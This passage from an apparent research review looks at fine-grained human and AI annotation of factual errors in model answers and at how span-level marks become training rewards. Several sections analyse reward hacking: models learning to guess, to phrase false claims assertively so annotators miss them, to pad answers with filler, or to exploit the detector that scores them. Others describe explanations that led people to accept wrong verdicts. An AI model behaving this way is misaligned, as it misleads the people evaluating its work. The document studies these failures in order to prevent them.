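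The CLIFF marks also allow a rough comparison of how many errors each method catches. CLIFF's annotators had found no errors in 20 of the 74 summaries, but the crowdworkers rejected at least one pair in 10 of those 20. Cattan and colleagues reviewed the 10 and concluded that 7 contained an error, 2 were open to interpretation and 1 was a mistake by the crowdworkers. One of the real errors was subtle. The summary said that talks between the United States and Russia were meant to "broker" a ceasefire in Syria, while the source said they were meant to sustain one. CLIFF's annotators had marked no errors in any summary that the crowdworkers fully accepted.

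This is the best available evidence that small units help people notice errors, although it concerns faithfulness and comes from single-sentence summaries, the annotators were different, and the researchers reviewed the disputes themselves. The crowdworkers needed more than six judgments per sentence, which would be a lot of work if each one required a web search.

Some errors still don't fit into the pairs. If a model describes John's damaged red car as blue, the method produces "What was damaged? John's blue car", which mixes a true statement with a false one. It also can't distinguish between missing a train because one was late and being late because one missed the train.

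The Curie example remains difficult too. "What did someone win? The Nobel Prize in Chemistry" and "When did someone win something? In 1903" are both true of her when considered separately. An annotator who keeps the full sentence in mind has to choose which question-answer pair to reject, and two people could again choose differently.

### Agreement without accuracy

Even a real rise in agreement wouldn't show that annotators find more errors. Take an answer with 100 sentences, 10 of them false, and two annotators who never mark a true sentence:

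| What the annotators find | Raw agreement | Randolph's kappa | Cohen's kappa | Recall of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each finds 2 errors, none in common | 96% | 0.92 | −0.02 | 20% |
| Each finds 8 errors, 6 in common | 96% | 0.92 | 0.73 | 80% |
| Both find the same 2 errors | 100% | 1 | 1 | 20% |

Randolph's kappa is the same in the first two rows, although the annotators in the second row find four times as many errors. Cohen's kappa differs between those rows, but it is perfect in the last row, where both annotators miss the same eight errors. That could easily happen if two of the errors are obvious and the rest sound plausible. Two annotators who accept everything without reading it would also agree perfectly.

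The physicians gave answers written by other physicians an average correctness score of 0.78 when they judged whole answers, but 0.99 when they judged individual sentences from the same answers. Bologna and colleagues suspect that the whole-answer ratings were unfair to the physician-written answers because these were shorter than the models' answers. But the physicians may also have noticed omissions, or problems between sentences, that they couldn't record one sentence at a time. Without an independent list of errors, we can't tell which score is more accurate.

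The physicians were also less consistent with themselves when judging sentences. At the end of the study, they rated six answers from the beginning again. Their correctness ratings matched their earlier ones 97% of the time for whole answers and 86% for sentences. Six answers are too few to establish a difference, but the result doesn't support the idea that smaller units make each person more reliable.

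Cecil and Freedman also found no gain in agreement, with alpha about as low for sections as for whole answers. Randolph's kappa for the section judgments would be about 0.7, so the apparent conflict with Bologna and colleagues may come largely from the choice of coefficient. Cecil and Freedman's annotators had to judge every section that made a factual claim but still missed most of the errors. Sections are larger than sentences, and judging separate claims might have worked better. But unclear units don't seem to have been the main difficulty, because the annotators agreed well (alpha 0.79) on whether a section made a factual claim.

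## Can AI systems help annotators find errors?

Splitting an answer into sentences or claims doesn't tell annotators which ones are false. Language models might, since GPT-5 found far more errors than the human annotators in Cecil and Freedman's study. Researchers have tried three ways of dividing the work:

- A model suggests possible errors and a person decides which are real.
- A model marks the errors on its own.
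- A model finds evidence, such as passages from web pages, and a person uses it to judge the statement.

### Suggesting errors to annotators

Confirming an error is usually easier for people than finding one. An annotator who reads "the third most common gas is argon, not carbon dioxide" can look up one fact instead of checking the whole answer.

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI (2022) used a model to help people criticise summaries. They trained it on critiques that annotators had written. One example critique corrects a summary that gives a story's setting as a medieval kingdom instead of a video game. Annotators from the same pool then criticised new summaries, some with the model's help and some without. Those with help saw eight suggested critiques and could adopt any of them with a click.

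Some of the summaries contained a flaw that another annotator had deliberately hidden. For these, the author of the flaw judged whether each critique was valid:

| | Without suggestions | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden flaws found | 27% | 45% |
| Valid critiques per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Share of critiques that were valid | 73% | 71% |

With the suggestions, annotators wrote more valid and more invalid critiques, but the share that were valid hardly changed. Based on the figures, invalid critiques rose from about 0.23 to 0.39 per summary.

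Most of the extra critiques were about missing information and fewer were about inaccurate statements, so the benefit for marking false statements may be smaller than the total increase. Annotators edited only 15% of the suggestions they adopted, so most of their extra critiques were in the model's words.

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, developed the idea further with CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that looks for bugs in code written by ChatGPT. They trained it as follows:

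1. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into ChatGPT's code and described each one.
2. They checked that an existing critic model missed the bug in at least one of three attempts, although the researchers didn't strictly enforce this.
3. They ranked several critiques of the altered code.
4. The researchers trained a reward model on the rankings, then used reinforcement learning to make CriticGPT write critiques that scored highly.

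Inserting bugs made the rankings more reliable, because contractors knew at least one thing that a good critique should mention.

CriticGPT caught substantially more inserted bugs than experienced contractors did, even though the contractors typically spent about 50 minutes on each critique. It also reported more nitpicks and more bugs that didn't exist. Contractors who edited CriticGPT's critiques produced more complete critiques than contractors working alone, with fewer invented bugs than CriticGPT alone. They often deleted its comments but less often added their own, and the edited critiques were no more complete than CriticGPT's.

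The researchers also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that a contractor had rated "flawless", most of which were unrelated to programming. Whenever it reported a problem, another contractor reviewed the answer with the critique in view. In 24% of these cases, the second contractor agreed that the problem substantially lowered the rating. When contractors re-rated "flawless" answers without critiques, they gave similarly low ratings only 6% of the time.

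Suggestions don't explain the whole difference between 24% and 6%. CriticGPT had selected the answers for review, so they probably contained more problems. Contractors may also have accepted some objections because they sounded plausible. But selecting answers for a second look is useful even if the second reader never sees the critique.

Peisakhovsky and colleagues built the FINAL benchmark of factual errors in summaries by correcting the labels from an earlier dataset and then having a model propose further errors. They told the model to favour recall over precision, and accepted or rejected each proposal themselves. The number of recorded errors rose 31%, from 1,627 to 2,131. Of 500 summaries that the earlier annotators had labelled consistent with their sources, 128 contained errors.

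However, nobody reread the summaries without the model's suggestions as a comparison. Riley and colleagues' translators added many marks just by reviewing their own work, so a second look alone might have found many of the same errors. The model was probably more useful for deciding where to look in the 500 summaries that seemed error-free.

### Marking errors without people

Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs as Span Annotators*, tested whether models could replace human annotators altogether. They gave six models from late 2024 and early 2025 the annotation guidelines and asked for a list of spans, each with an error type and an explanation. There were three tasks:

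| Texts | What annotators marked | Human annotators | Best model's F1 | Best F1 ignoring type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,200 weather forecasts, phone descriptions and football reports, written from data | Six types of problem, including contradictions of the data | Crowdworkers who had passed a test | 0.33 | 0.46 |
| 2,854 translations from English into nine languages | Major and minor translation errors | Professional translators | 0.26 | 0.37 |
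| 100 news articles | 18 propaganda techniques, such as appeals to fear | Experts | 0.14 | 0.34 |

The F1 scores compare the models' marks with the human marks and give partial credit for overlapping spans. The first task is the closest to marking factual errors, although it tests whether text is faithful to data that annotators can see. The propaganda task does not test factual accuracy.

All the scores are low, but people also agreed poorly with one another. On the texts written from data, the best three models agreed with the crowdworkers about as well as the crowdworkers agreed with each other. Agreement among the researchers themselves averaged an F1 of only 0.44. Only 50 of 230 crowdworkers qualified for the work, which required scoring above 0.5 against the researchers' marks on five selected examples.

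The models did worse than people on propaganda. Kasner and colleagues compared them using gamma, an agreement score that corrects for chance and allows for near misses. Experts had reached 0.31 before discussing their differences, while the best model reached about 0.20.

To find out whether the people or the models were to blame for the disagreements, the researchers judged a sample of individual marks. These are the results for the texts written from data, with the six models in two groups:

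| Who made the marks | Marks judged | Correct | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | 108 | 45% | 29% |
| DeepSeek-R1, o3-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 54 | 61% | 4% |
| Llama 3.3, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54 | 35% | 44% |

The remaining marks were partly correct, had the wrong error type or were impossible to judge. The reasoning models DeepSeek-R1, o3-mini and Gemini, which work through a problem before answering, made far fewer outright mistakes than the crowdworkers.

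The sample is small, and the researchers took the same number of marks for each error type from every model, so the percentages give too much weight to rare types. The percentages also measure only precision. Still, the models' correct marks overlapped only 51% with human marks, even when the researchers ignored error types. Differences in where marks start and end could explain some of the mismatch, but the crowdworkers probably missed many real errors too.

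The models often found a real problem but labeled it as the wrong type of error, and they sometimes marked harmless rounding or stray formatting as errors. Clearer guidelines might prevent these mistakes. Other mistakes came from misreading the data, such as reporting that there were no wind speed measurements when the data included them. Occasionally a model marked a passage as an error and then described it as correct in its explanation.

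Detailed guidelines improved the scores of both models the researchers tested with and without them, but worked examples helped one and hurt the other. Asking Llama 3.3 to reason step by step reduced its marks from 2.4 per text to 0.8, because it tended to find reasons not to mark errors.

Crowdworkers cost about $500 per 1,000 texts and took 129 seconds per text, while o3-mini cost $3.60 per 1,000 and took 22 seconds per text. A developer could run o3-mini several times on every text and still have most of the money left to pay people to review the results.

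### Training a checker on a model's labels

Labels from AI models are cheap, so researchers can also use them to train a specialised error checker on far more data. *Learning to Verify Summary Facts with Fine-Grained LLM Feedback* (Oh, Choi and colleagues, 2024) describes two versions of a small model, Llama 3 8B, trained to find unfaithful sentences in summaries. One was trained on 5,853 summaries labelled by people, and the other on 102,640 labelled by the larger Llama 3 70B.

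The test used 693 summaries with human labels and measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracy on faithful sentences and the accuracy on unfaithful ones. The small model scored 57.4% without training, 69.8% when trained on human labels, and 73.4% when trained on model labels.

The advantage seems to come from the number of labels. The small model scored 68.6% with 12,830 model-labelled summaries, slightly less than with a human-labelled set less than half that size. It scored 71.6% with 25,660. Oh and colleagues estimate that one human label is worth about five model labels, but this is a rough figure, since doubling the data again to 51,320 summaries lowered the score to 69.4%.

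The paper also argues that fine-grained human labels are so unreliable that they don't differ significantly in quality from model labels. It cites kappas between 0.11 and 0.49 for the human-labelled datasets it used. But a low kappa shows only that people disagreed, and the researchers didn't compare both sets of labels with a more trustworthy reference. Their own estimate that one human label is worth five model labels suggests that the human labels were better.

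The lowest kappas, 0.11 and 0.17, also come from medical and legal summaries with very few errors. After the researchers removed sentences on which the annotators disagreed, only 19 of 440 sentences in the training data from these summaries had an error label. Errors this rare tend to lower kappa.

### Checking claims against search results

A model that relies on memory can get the same facts wrong as an annotator. Search-based checkers reduce this risk by looking for evidence about each claim. One influential example, SAFE (Wei et al., 2024), uses Google Search to check the claims in a long answer and counts how many are supported and how many are not.

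The choice of source can affect the result. *FactAlign* (2024) used a version of SAFE that searched Wikipedia instead of Google to save money. This version's counts correlated with the original's at 0.93 for supported claims, but only 0.82 for unsupported claims.

At Google DeepMind, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, trained a model to check single sentences from Gemini's answers. It works like this:

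1. The model splits the sentence into factual claims.
2. It searches the web for reputable evidence about each claim.
3. It selects quotations from the pages it finds.
4. It explains what the evidence implies about each claim.
5. It rates each claim and then the whole sentence.

The researchers run the model 50 times, discard badly formatted results and use the most common rating. The model's confidence is the share of the remaining runs that gave this rating. For the last sentence of the gas answer, the model should find a page on the composition of the atmosphere, quote the figures for argon and carbon dioxide, and rate the sentence inaccurate. If 40 of 50 usable runs gave that rating, its confidence would be 80%.

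On 1,918 sentences, the model's ratings matched those of high-quality human raters 87.7% of the time. Online participants who did their own research matched the high-quality raters 75.1% of the time individually and 80.6% by majority vote. These figures include true sentences correctly accepted, so they don't measure what share of the errors the model or the participants found.

The model was much less reliable when its confidence was low. For the 280 sentences where confidence was 62% or less, it was right 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for the participants' majority vote. Using people's ratings for those sentences and the model's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The researchers chose the 62% threshold because it was among the best for these same sentences, so the gain would probably be a little smaller on new ones.

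With this method, people check only 15% of the sentences, but they never see the model's confident mistakes. The reported figures imply that the model was wrong about roughly 125 of the 1,638 sentences it kept, more than half of all its mistakes.

### When explanations mislead

Suggestions can also make people worse at spotting errors. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023), 80 people each judged 20 claims, half of them false. The claims came from a game in which players try to fool one another, and checking each one took at least two sentences from Wikipedia.

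Some participants saw an explanation from ChatGPT that included a verdict, which was right for 78% of the claims. Others saw ten Wikipedia passages, both the passages and the explanation, or ChatGPT's arguments for and against the claim:

| What participants saw | Accuracy when ChatGPT's verdict was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Only the claim | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
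| Explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Explanation and passages | 87% | 43% |
| Arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% |

Overall, people were about as accurate with ChatGPT's explanations (74%) as with passages (73%), and they took one minute per claim instead of two and a half. But when ChatGPT was wrong, people who read its explanation did worse than chance. Showing the passages as well didn't significantly help, although people spent time reading them.

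Showing people arguments for and against a claim made them less likely to follow a wrong verdict, but it also made correct verdicts less useful. ChatGPT could invent evidence for the wrong side. For example, one false claim was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third in career wins. When arguing against the claim, ChatGPT correctly wrote that he ranked fifth, but when arguing for it, ChatGPT wrote that he ranked third according to Wikipedia.

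A more accurate model would make explanations more useful on average. If the accuracies in the table stayed the same, explanations would work better than passages whenever the model was right more than about 70% of the time. But a larger share of the remaining mistakes would be the model's own, and annotators who follow the model would be poor at catching them.

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, found a similar problem. They asked 162 people to judge answers that an AI system had given about science news articles, such as where a study took place. On average, 30% of the answers were wrong. Each participant could consult either the full article, three retrieved passages or an explanation from a model:

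| | Full article | Passages | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per correct judgment | 46 seconds | 33 seconds | 25 seconds |
| Accuracy | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Wrong answers caught (estimate) | 74% | 81% | 40% |
| Correct answers rejected (estimate) | 9% | 16% | 2% |

The estimates follow from the reported accuracy and acceptance rates, assuming that exactly 30% of answers were wrong. The differences in overall accuracy weren't statistically significant, but people who read explanations caught far fewer errors. They also trusted the AI system that produced the answers more than the other groups did, though they trusted the explanations no more than those groups trusted the article or passages.

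The experiment probably exaggerates the harm from a typical assistant. Irons and colleagues told the explaining model to justify every answer, including the wrong ones, although it sometimes objected. They also told participants that the model would check whether the answers were correct. A model trained to find faults, like CriticGPT, might instead persuade people to mark true statements as false.

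### Showing evidence without a verdict

Jain and colleagues tested which parts of their checker's output help people. They showed participants nine combinations of search results, quotations, reasoning, verdicts and confidence scores, and compared these participants with an unaided group. They focused on the 280 sentences where the checker had low confidence.

Only the combination of search results and selected quotations significantly improved overall accuracy. When the checker's hidden verdict was right, accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3%. When the verdict was wrong, accuracy was 64.0%, compared with 61.5% for the unaided group. Participants who also saw the checker's reasoning and verdict reached 84% to 86% when the checker was right, but did significantly worse than the unaided group when it was wrong.

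The evidence for an overall benefit is fairly weak. The result had a p-value of 0.023, and nine independent comparisons would produce at least one result that strong by luck about one time in five. In a follow-up, the researchers gave people search results and quotations for the low-confidence sentences and used the checker's ratings for the rest. Accuracy on the full set was 91.3%, compared with 89.3% when people had no help.

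However, practice probably explains some of the improvement, because the unaided ratings came from an earlier round. Individual accuracy without help later rose from 75.1% to 82.7%, and combining those more experienced raters with the checker gave 90.3%. By then, quotations made no significant difference, and showing the checker's full output, including its verdict and confidence, made people less accurate.

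Passages also have to contain the right evidence. In Si and colleagues' study, the ten passages included everything needed to check a claim 81.5% of the time. Irons and colleagues' participants rejected more correct answers when they saw passages, particularly when the answer summarised several parts of the article. They may have done so because they couldn't confirm these answers.

### Keeping annotators independent

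Annotators could also mark the answer themselves before they see any suggestions. Jain and colleagues cite evidence that asking people for an initial decision can make them rely less on AI advice. Marking first also records what each person found alone, as it did in Cecil and Freedman's study, where practitioners gave a verdict before reading the comments. But each annotator has to do a full first pass, so the suggestions save little time.

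A project can also include false suggestions to check whether annotators are relying too much on a model. In the gas answer, the model might wrongly flag the claim that nitrogen is the most common gas, and an annotator who accepts this suggestion probably isn't checking. Riley and colleagues' fake marks worked this way, and one reviewer accepted far more of them than most reviewers did. Such a test can therefore identify people whose decisions need another look.

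To test whether annotators still read the parts that the model didn't flag, a project could plant errors in the answers and keep them out of the model's suggestions. False suggestions can't test this. Such planted errors can rule out many annotators, since most of Schmidtová and colleagues' crowdworkers failed their checks even without AI suggestions. But the share of unflagged errors that annotators catch is worth knowing, because errors that both the model and the annotator miss will stay in the data.

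## How are marked errors used to train a model, and do they help?

Before a model can be trained on a highlighted error, engineers must convert the highlight into a reward for part of the answer, a corrected version for the model to prefer, or a list of words for the model to avoid. In the two main studies with human marks, the resulting models did better than models trained on whole-answer comparisons. It is less clear whether knowing the location of each error caused the improvement. When annotators miss an error, training can reward the model for a false statement.

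### A reward for each sentence

Wu and colleagues trained a model to use supplied Wikipedia passages to answer questions such as when the French joined the American Revolution. They started with T5-large, a small model by current standards, and taught it the task with 1,000 human-written answers. The model then answered about 3,350 more questions, and 15 workers who had passed a qualification task marked the errors in its answers.

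The researchers used these marks, each with an error type and a start and end position, to train three reward models:

| Reward model | What it looks for | Unit it scores | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text | Part of a sentence, split at commas and semicolons | 0.3 |
| Factuality | Statements that the passages contradict or don't mention | Sentence | 0.5 |
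| Completeness | Missing information | Whole answer | 0.3 |

Workers agreed on which sentences were faulty far more often than on exactly where each error began and ended. For the factuality reward, the researchers therefore counted a sentence as faulty if a worker had marked a factual error anywhere in it, and ignored the error's exact boundaries.

During reinforcement learning, the reward for each token is:

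r_t = Σ_k Σ_j 1(t = T_jk) · w_k · R_k(x, y, j) − β · log[P(a_t | s_t) / P_init(a_t | s_t)]

- r_t is the reward for token number t.
- k runs over the three reward models, and j runs over the units that each one scores.
- T_jk is the position of the last token in unit j. The expression 1(t = T_jk) equals 1 at that position and 0 everywhere else, so the reward for a sentence arrives at its last token.
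- w_k is the weight of reward model k.
- R_k(x, y, j) is the score that reward model k gives to unit j of answer y to prompt x. For relevance and factuality it is +1 if the reward model sees no error and −1 if it sees one.
- In the last term, a_t is the token and s_t is all the text before it. P is the probability that the model in training gives to the token, and P_init is the probability from the model before reinforcement learning. This term penalises the model for drifting too far from its original behaviour, and β sets the size of the penalty.

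If the factuality model judges the gas answer correctly, the first three sentences each earn +0.5, and the fourth, which is false, earns −0.5 right after it ends. The learning algorithm makes tokens more likely if the rewards that follow them are better than expected, and less likely if those rewards are worse.

The same workers then marked errors in answers to 200 test questions. They found fewer factual errors from the model trained this way than from one trained with ordinary RLHF, although ordinary RLHF had already reduced them a lot. The factuality reward model accepted 74.9% of sentences before reinforcement learning, 78.1% after ordinary RLHF and 81.6% after the fine-grained version. These percentages are biased towards the fine-grained version because it was trained with that same reward model, but the workers' marks gave the same ranking.

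Workers who compared whole answers preferred the fine-grained version in 30.5% of cases and ordinary RLHF in 24.5%, with the rest tied. With 200 questions, a gap of that size could easily be chance. Marking errors took about as long as comparing answers, at around six minutes per question.

The two methods differ in more than where the reward arrives, because the fine-grained version also defined relevance, factuality and completeness separately and could give each its own weight. Another experiment in the paper comes closer to isolating the effect of location. Wu and colleagues trained GPT-2 to write less toxic text, using scores from an existing toxicity detector. One version received a single reward at the end, while the other received a reward for each sentence, equal to the change that sentence made to the toxicity score. These changes add up to the final score, apart from a constant,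 so the versions differ mainly in where the reward arrives.

Average toxicity, taking the worst of four attempts at each prompt, fell from 0.192 to 0.130 with a single reward and to 0.081 with sentence rewards. This is good evidence that localised rewards help when the scorer is reliable. However, a false sentence about argon is harder to detect than toxicity, which is usually visible in the wording.

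The question-answering results also depend on the supplied passages. When the researchers reduced the weight on relevance, answers became longer and the factuality model accepted more of them, apparently because the model took more of its text from the passages. When they removed the relevance reward, average length rose from 102 to 179 and the model copied large amounts of text from them. Copying is a safe way to stay faithful to a source, but a model that has to answer from memory has no source to copy.

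### Rewriting what annotators dislike

CH-Wang and colleagues used marks to improve answers instead of scoring them. Their method works like this:

1. Llama 3.1 8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, writes two answers to a demanding question about a document, such as a news article or a restaurant review.
2. An annotator highlights passages they like or dislike and ticks reasons for each.
3. The same model rewrites each disliked passage in turn, working from left to right and producing a full new version each time.
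4. Each version and the one after it become a preference pair, with the later version as the preferred answer.

Suppose an annotator dislikes the needless opening sentence and the words "carbon dioxide" in the gas answer. The model first rewrites the opening, then changes "carbon dioxide" to "argon". The original answer and the first revision form one pair, and the first and second revisions form another. The answers in each pair differ in only one respect, so it is clear what the model should learn.

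In total, 277 answers produced 1,303 such pairs. The full procedure gives about ten training pairs for every two answers compared, up from one with a comparison alone. Marking added only 9% to the time needed for the comparison.

The researchers trained the same model on different kinds of pair. Four people then compared the resulting models' answers to 40 new prompts, and the researchers converted their choices into Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players:

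| Training pairs | Elo |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 1383 |
| Two ordinary answers, one preferred | 1465 |
| Original answer and a version with the first disliked passage fixed | 1525 |
| Original answer and the full rewrite | 1612 |
| Each version and the next | 1634 |

The 169-point gap between ordinary pairs and step-by-step pairs implies that people would choose the step-by-step model's answer about 73% of the time. The 95% confidence interval runs from 4 to 247 points, which corresponds to choosing that answer 51% to 81% of the time, so the improvement is probably real but could be tiny. The difference between step-by-step pairs and full rewrites is well within the margin of error.

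Annotators' agreement on exact spans was negligible, but this method can work despite this. The model may edit beyond the highlighted words, so an annotator who marks "carbon dioxide" and one who marks the whole sentence can prompt the same correction. Even when annotators have different corrections in mind, as with the Curie sentence, both can lead to a better answer.

The study gives little evidence about factuality, however, because the marks record preferences, and "factually wrong" was only one of 19 listed reasons for disliking a passage. Nobody checked whether the trained models made fewer false statements. The model also has to supply the correction itself, so a mark on "carbon dioxide" helps only if the model can name the right gas. CH-Wang and colleagues note that the method may not improve models that are much larger.

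The model might also have improved its answers without the marks. CH-Wang and colleagues didn't test rewrites made without feedback, but Sachdeva, Song and colleagues (2024) ran a similar comparison. For their dataset, *HaluQuestQA*, experts in seven fields marked about 1,800 spans in answers to 698 questions from a Reddit forum. Each question had one human-written answer and one from GPT-4. The marks cover five kinds of error, including factual ones, but the researchers used only the marks for incomplete answers to train a critic model. The critic identifies incomplete sentences and gives reasons, and another model revises the answer.

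An automatic metric then estimated how many answers contained errors:

| Source of questions | Original answers | Revised after a general request for a more complete and accurate answer | Revised with the critic's feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASQA (ambiguous factual questions) | 34.8% | 18.7% | 16.6% |
| ELI5 (questions from Reddit) | 22.9% | 6.1% | 3.8% |

Simply asking for a revision produced most of the improvement, and the critic's feedback removed about two more percentage points. On about 50 *HaluQuestQA* answers, the experts' own feedback did no better than the general request. People preferred the critic-guided revisions to the original answers 84% of the time, but didn't compare them with revisions from the general request.

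The critic wasn't very accurate, which may explain part of this. Its choice of sentences matched the experts' exactly in only 37% of cases. Missing information is also hard to assign to a sentence, so marks on false statements might be more useful.

### What a missed error does to the reward

When each sentence gets its own reward, a sentence with no marked error is rewarded as correct. If an annotator overlooks the false sentence about carbon dioxide, that sentence earns the same reward as the true one about nitrogen.

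Suppose an unmarked sentence earns +w and a marked one earns −w. If annotators catch a share r of false sentences, a false sentence earns −w with probability r and +w with probability 1 − r. Its average reward is:

−wr + w(1 − r) = w(1 − 2r)

The expected reward for adding a false sentence is −w with perfect recall and zero when annotators catch half the errors. At a recall of 0.2, about what Cecil and Freedman found for first-pass annotators, it is +0.6w, so the model gets more reward for including a false sentence than for leaving it out.

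When the model can write either a true sentence or a false one, the true one still gets more reward on average, as long as annotators mark false sentences more often than true ones. If annotators wrongly mark a share f of true sentences, a true sentence gets an average reward of w(1 − 2f), which is 2w(r − f) more than a false one. With r = 0.2 and no false alarms, this difference is 0.4w, compared with 2w for perfect annotators.

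The problem is worse when the model's answer is likely to be wrong. Suppose its guess for the third most common gas has a 30% chance of being right. With perfect annotators, guessing gets an average reward of 0.3w − 0.7w = −0.4w, so the model does better by stopping after oxygen. With a recall of 0.2, a wrong guess gets 0.6w on average. Guessing then gets 0.3w + 0.7 × 0.6w = 0.72w, so training would teach the model to guess.

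A larger penalty could make the average reward for a false sentence negative. If an unmarked sentence gets a reward of w and a marked one gets a penalty of c, this happens when c exceeds w(1 − r)/r, where r is recall. At a recall of 0.2, that threshold is 4w. Alternatively, unmarked sentences could get no reward and marked ones a penalty of w, so that a false sentence averages −wr, which is negative at any recall above zero. But then a true sentence gets no reward either, so training would need some other incentive for the model to say anything, such as a reward for completeness.

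In practice, annotators' marks are used to train a reward model, which is then used to train the language model. The reward model can compound the annotators' misses or correct for them. Suppose annotators miss 80% of errors at random. Any false sentence is then more likely to be labelled "no error" than "error", so a reward model that outputs the more likely label would learn to accept every false sentence. A reward model that outputs a probability could learn that false sentences have a 20% chance of being marked and true ones perhaps 1%. Engineers could then penalise any sentence above, say, 10%, and catch many of the errors that individual annotators missed.

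This repair fails when the misses are systematic. In Hosking and colleagues' experiment, crowdworkers caught at most 57% of faulty answers written in a cautious tone and 9% of those written in an assertive tone. If the same rates applied to sentences, a false sentence would earn −0.14w when phrased cautiously and +0.82w when phrased assertively. The model could therefore raise its reward by keeping the false claim and sounding more certain. More of its errors would then be the kind people miss, and recall would fall further. Hiring more annotators wouldn't help much if they all overlooked the same errors.

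The problem should be milder in Wu and colleagues' study, because the workers had the relevant passages in front of them. Workers didn't have to check irrelevant text for factual errors, so the researchers left sentences marked only as irrelevant out of the factuality model's training data. Otherwise, the model would have learned to treat unchecked statements as true. The researchers couldn't exclude errors that workers looked for but missed, because nothing identifies them.

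Missed errors cause fewer problems in CH-Wang and colleagues' rewriting method. If nobody marks "carbon dioxide", the phrase will usually appear in both versions of the answer, so training on the pair won't teach the model to prefer or avoid it. But the researchers first trained the model to imitate the fully rewritten answers, which would teach it to repeat any errors left in them.

### Training on errors that models locate

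Labels from a model are cheap enough to cover every answer produced during training. In *HARPO*, Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained a small detector on RAGTruth, a dataset in which people marked passages that a source text doesn't support. During training, the detector received one point for following the required format. If it also correctly classified whether the answer contained such a passage, it received a bonus equal to the F1 score between its spans and the human ones. On the test set, it detected 72% of the answers with unsupported passages, and 86% of the answers it flagged did contain one. It was much worse at locating the passages, with a character-level F1 of 0.50.

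The researchers then used the detector to reward a language model. An answer with no flagged passages gets 1 plus a reward for good writing. An answer with any flagged passage gets no writing reward and a penalty equal to the flagged share of its text.

Under this formula, the location of a flag matters very little. If the detector flagged only "carbon dioxide" in the gas answer, the reward would be about −0.08, compared with about −0.18 if it flagged the whole sentence. Both are far below the reward for an answer with no flag, so the reward depends mostly on whether the detector flags anything at all. This makes the detector's poor localisation fairly harmless. The formula also removes the incentive to add sentences, since an extra sentence adds nothing to the reward for faithfulness and could trigger a flag.

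These are the results for Qwen3-4B, one of five models the researchers trained:

| Training | Summaries with unsupported content, according to the detector | Creative-writing score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.3% | 17.0% |
| Writing reward only | 24.3% | 43.4% |
| Faithfulness reward only | 0.7% | 9.7% |
| HARPO | 1.1% | 27.5% |

The model trained only to write well became much less faithful, and the one trained only to be faithful wrote worse and gave shorter answers. HARPO's combined reward improved both writing and faithfulness over the original model.

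However, the same detector supplied the rewards and measured the results. If it misses a certain kind of unsupported statement, a model could learn to make more of those statements and still appear to improve. Yu and colleagues acknowledge this. They also ran each experiment only once. An independent detector or a sample of human judgments would show how much of the fall from 7.3% to 1.1% is real.

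Penalising particular words makes more direct use of location. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization via Span-Level Fine-Tuning*, had GPT-4o mark unfaithful passages in about 112,000 summaries by four smaller models. They trained each model to imitate the summaries without marks and tried three ways of learning from the rest:

- **Gradient ascent** reverses the usual training objective on the marked words, adding log p to the loss, where p is the probability the model gives to a word. The loss keeps falling without limit as p approaches zero, so the model never runs out of reason to push the probability down.
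- **Unlikelihood training** adds −log(1 − p) instead. This approaches zero as the word becomes unlikely, so the pressure fades once the model has learned to avoid it.
- **Task vector negation** trains one copy of the model on faithful summaries and another on unfaithful ones. The researchers then add part of the first copy's changes to the original model and subtract part of the second's.

Gradient ascent helped only slightly, and only when the marked words had a weight of about 1%. Larger weights could leave the model unable to write coherent text. Unlikelihood training and task vector negation worked better. For Llama 3.1 8B on summaries of chat conversations, they raised faithfulness, as scored by GPT-4o, from 4.58 to 4.75 and 4.76 respectively. A separate metric that doesn't use GPT-4o also improved, so the gain isn't just a result of using GPT-4o for both the labels and the scores.

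The comparison doesn't show that marking the exact words was necessary. The baseline model learned only from faithful summaries, so the other models may have benefited simply from seeing unfaithful ones. A better test would compare penalising every word of the unfaithful summaries with penalising only the marked words.

Misplaced marks are also a bigger risk here than with sentence rewards. If GPT-4o marked "third most" in the gas answer instead of "carbon dioxide", the model would learn to avoid a harmless phrase. Huang and colleagues didn't measure how accurate GPT-4o's marks were. On a different task, Kasner and colleagues inspected marks by a group of models that included GPT-4o and found that 44% were wrong.

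### Rewards from automatic claim checks

HARPO and the summary experiments measure faithfulness to a supplied text. To train for factuality, developers can have software split each answer into claims, search for evidence and check every claim. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) describes one such reward:

reward = (supported claims / all claims) + λ · log(1 + supported claims) + μ · relevance

Here λ and μ are weights, and an LLM judge scores relevance. This formula counts a claim as supported only if the checker finds evidence for it, whereas Wu and colleagues' method counts a sentence as true unless the reward model flags it. A true claim that the search fails to confirm therefore earns nothing, just like a false claim that can't be traced.

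The λ term is meant to discourage evasive answers. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) points out that a model can exploit a factuality score by giving less detail. If the only reward were the share of supported claims, "Nitrogen is the most common gas" would score a perfect 1, while a full answer with one mistake would score less.

Rewarding the number of supported claims gives a model the opposite incentive, to pad its answers. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) found that a reward based on supported and total claims rises with the number of "filler" claims, which are true but irrelevant to the question. About two fifths of responses from the methods that gave long answers contained filler. The reward included a term for relevance, but the factuality term outweighed it.

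Filler raises the share of supported claims even without a bonus for making more claims. If an answer has four supported claims and one false one, 80% of its claims are supported. Adding five true but pointless claims raises that to 90%, although the false claim is still there.

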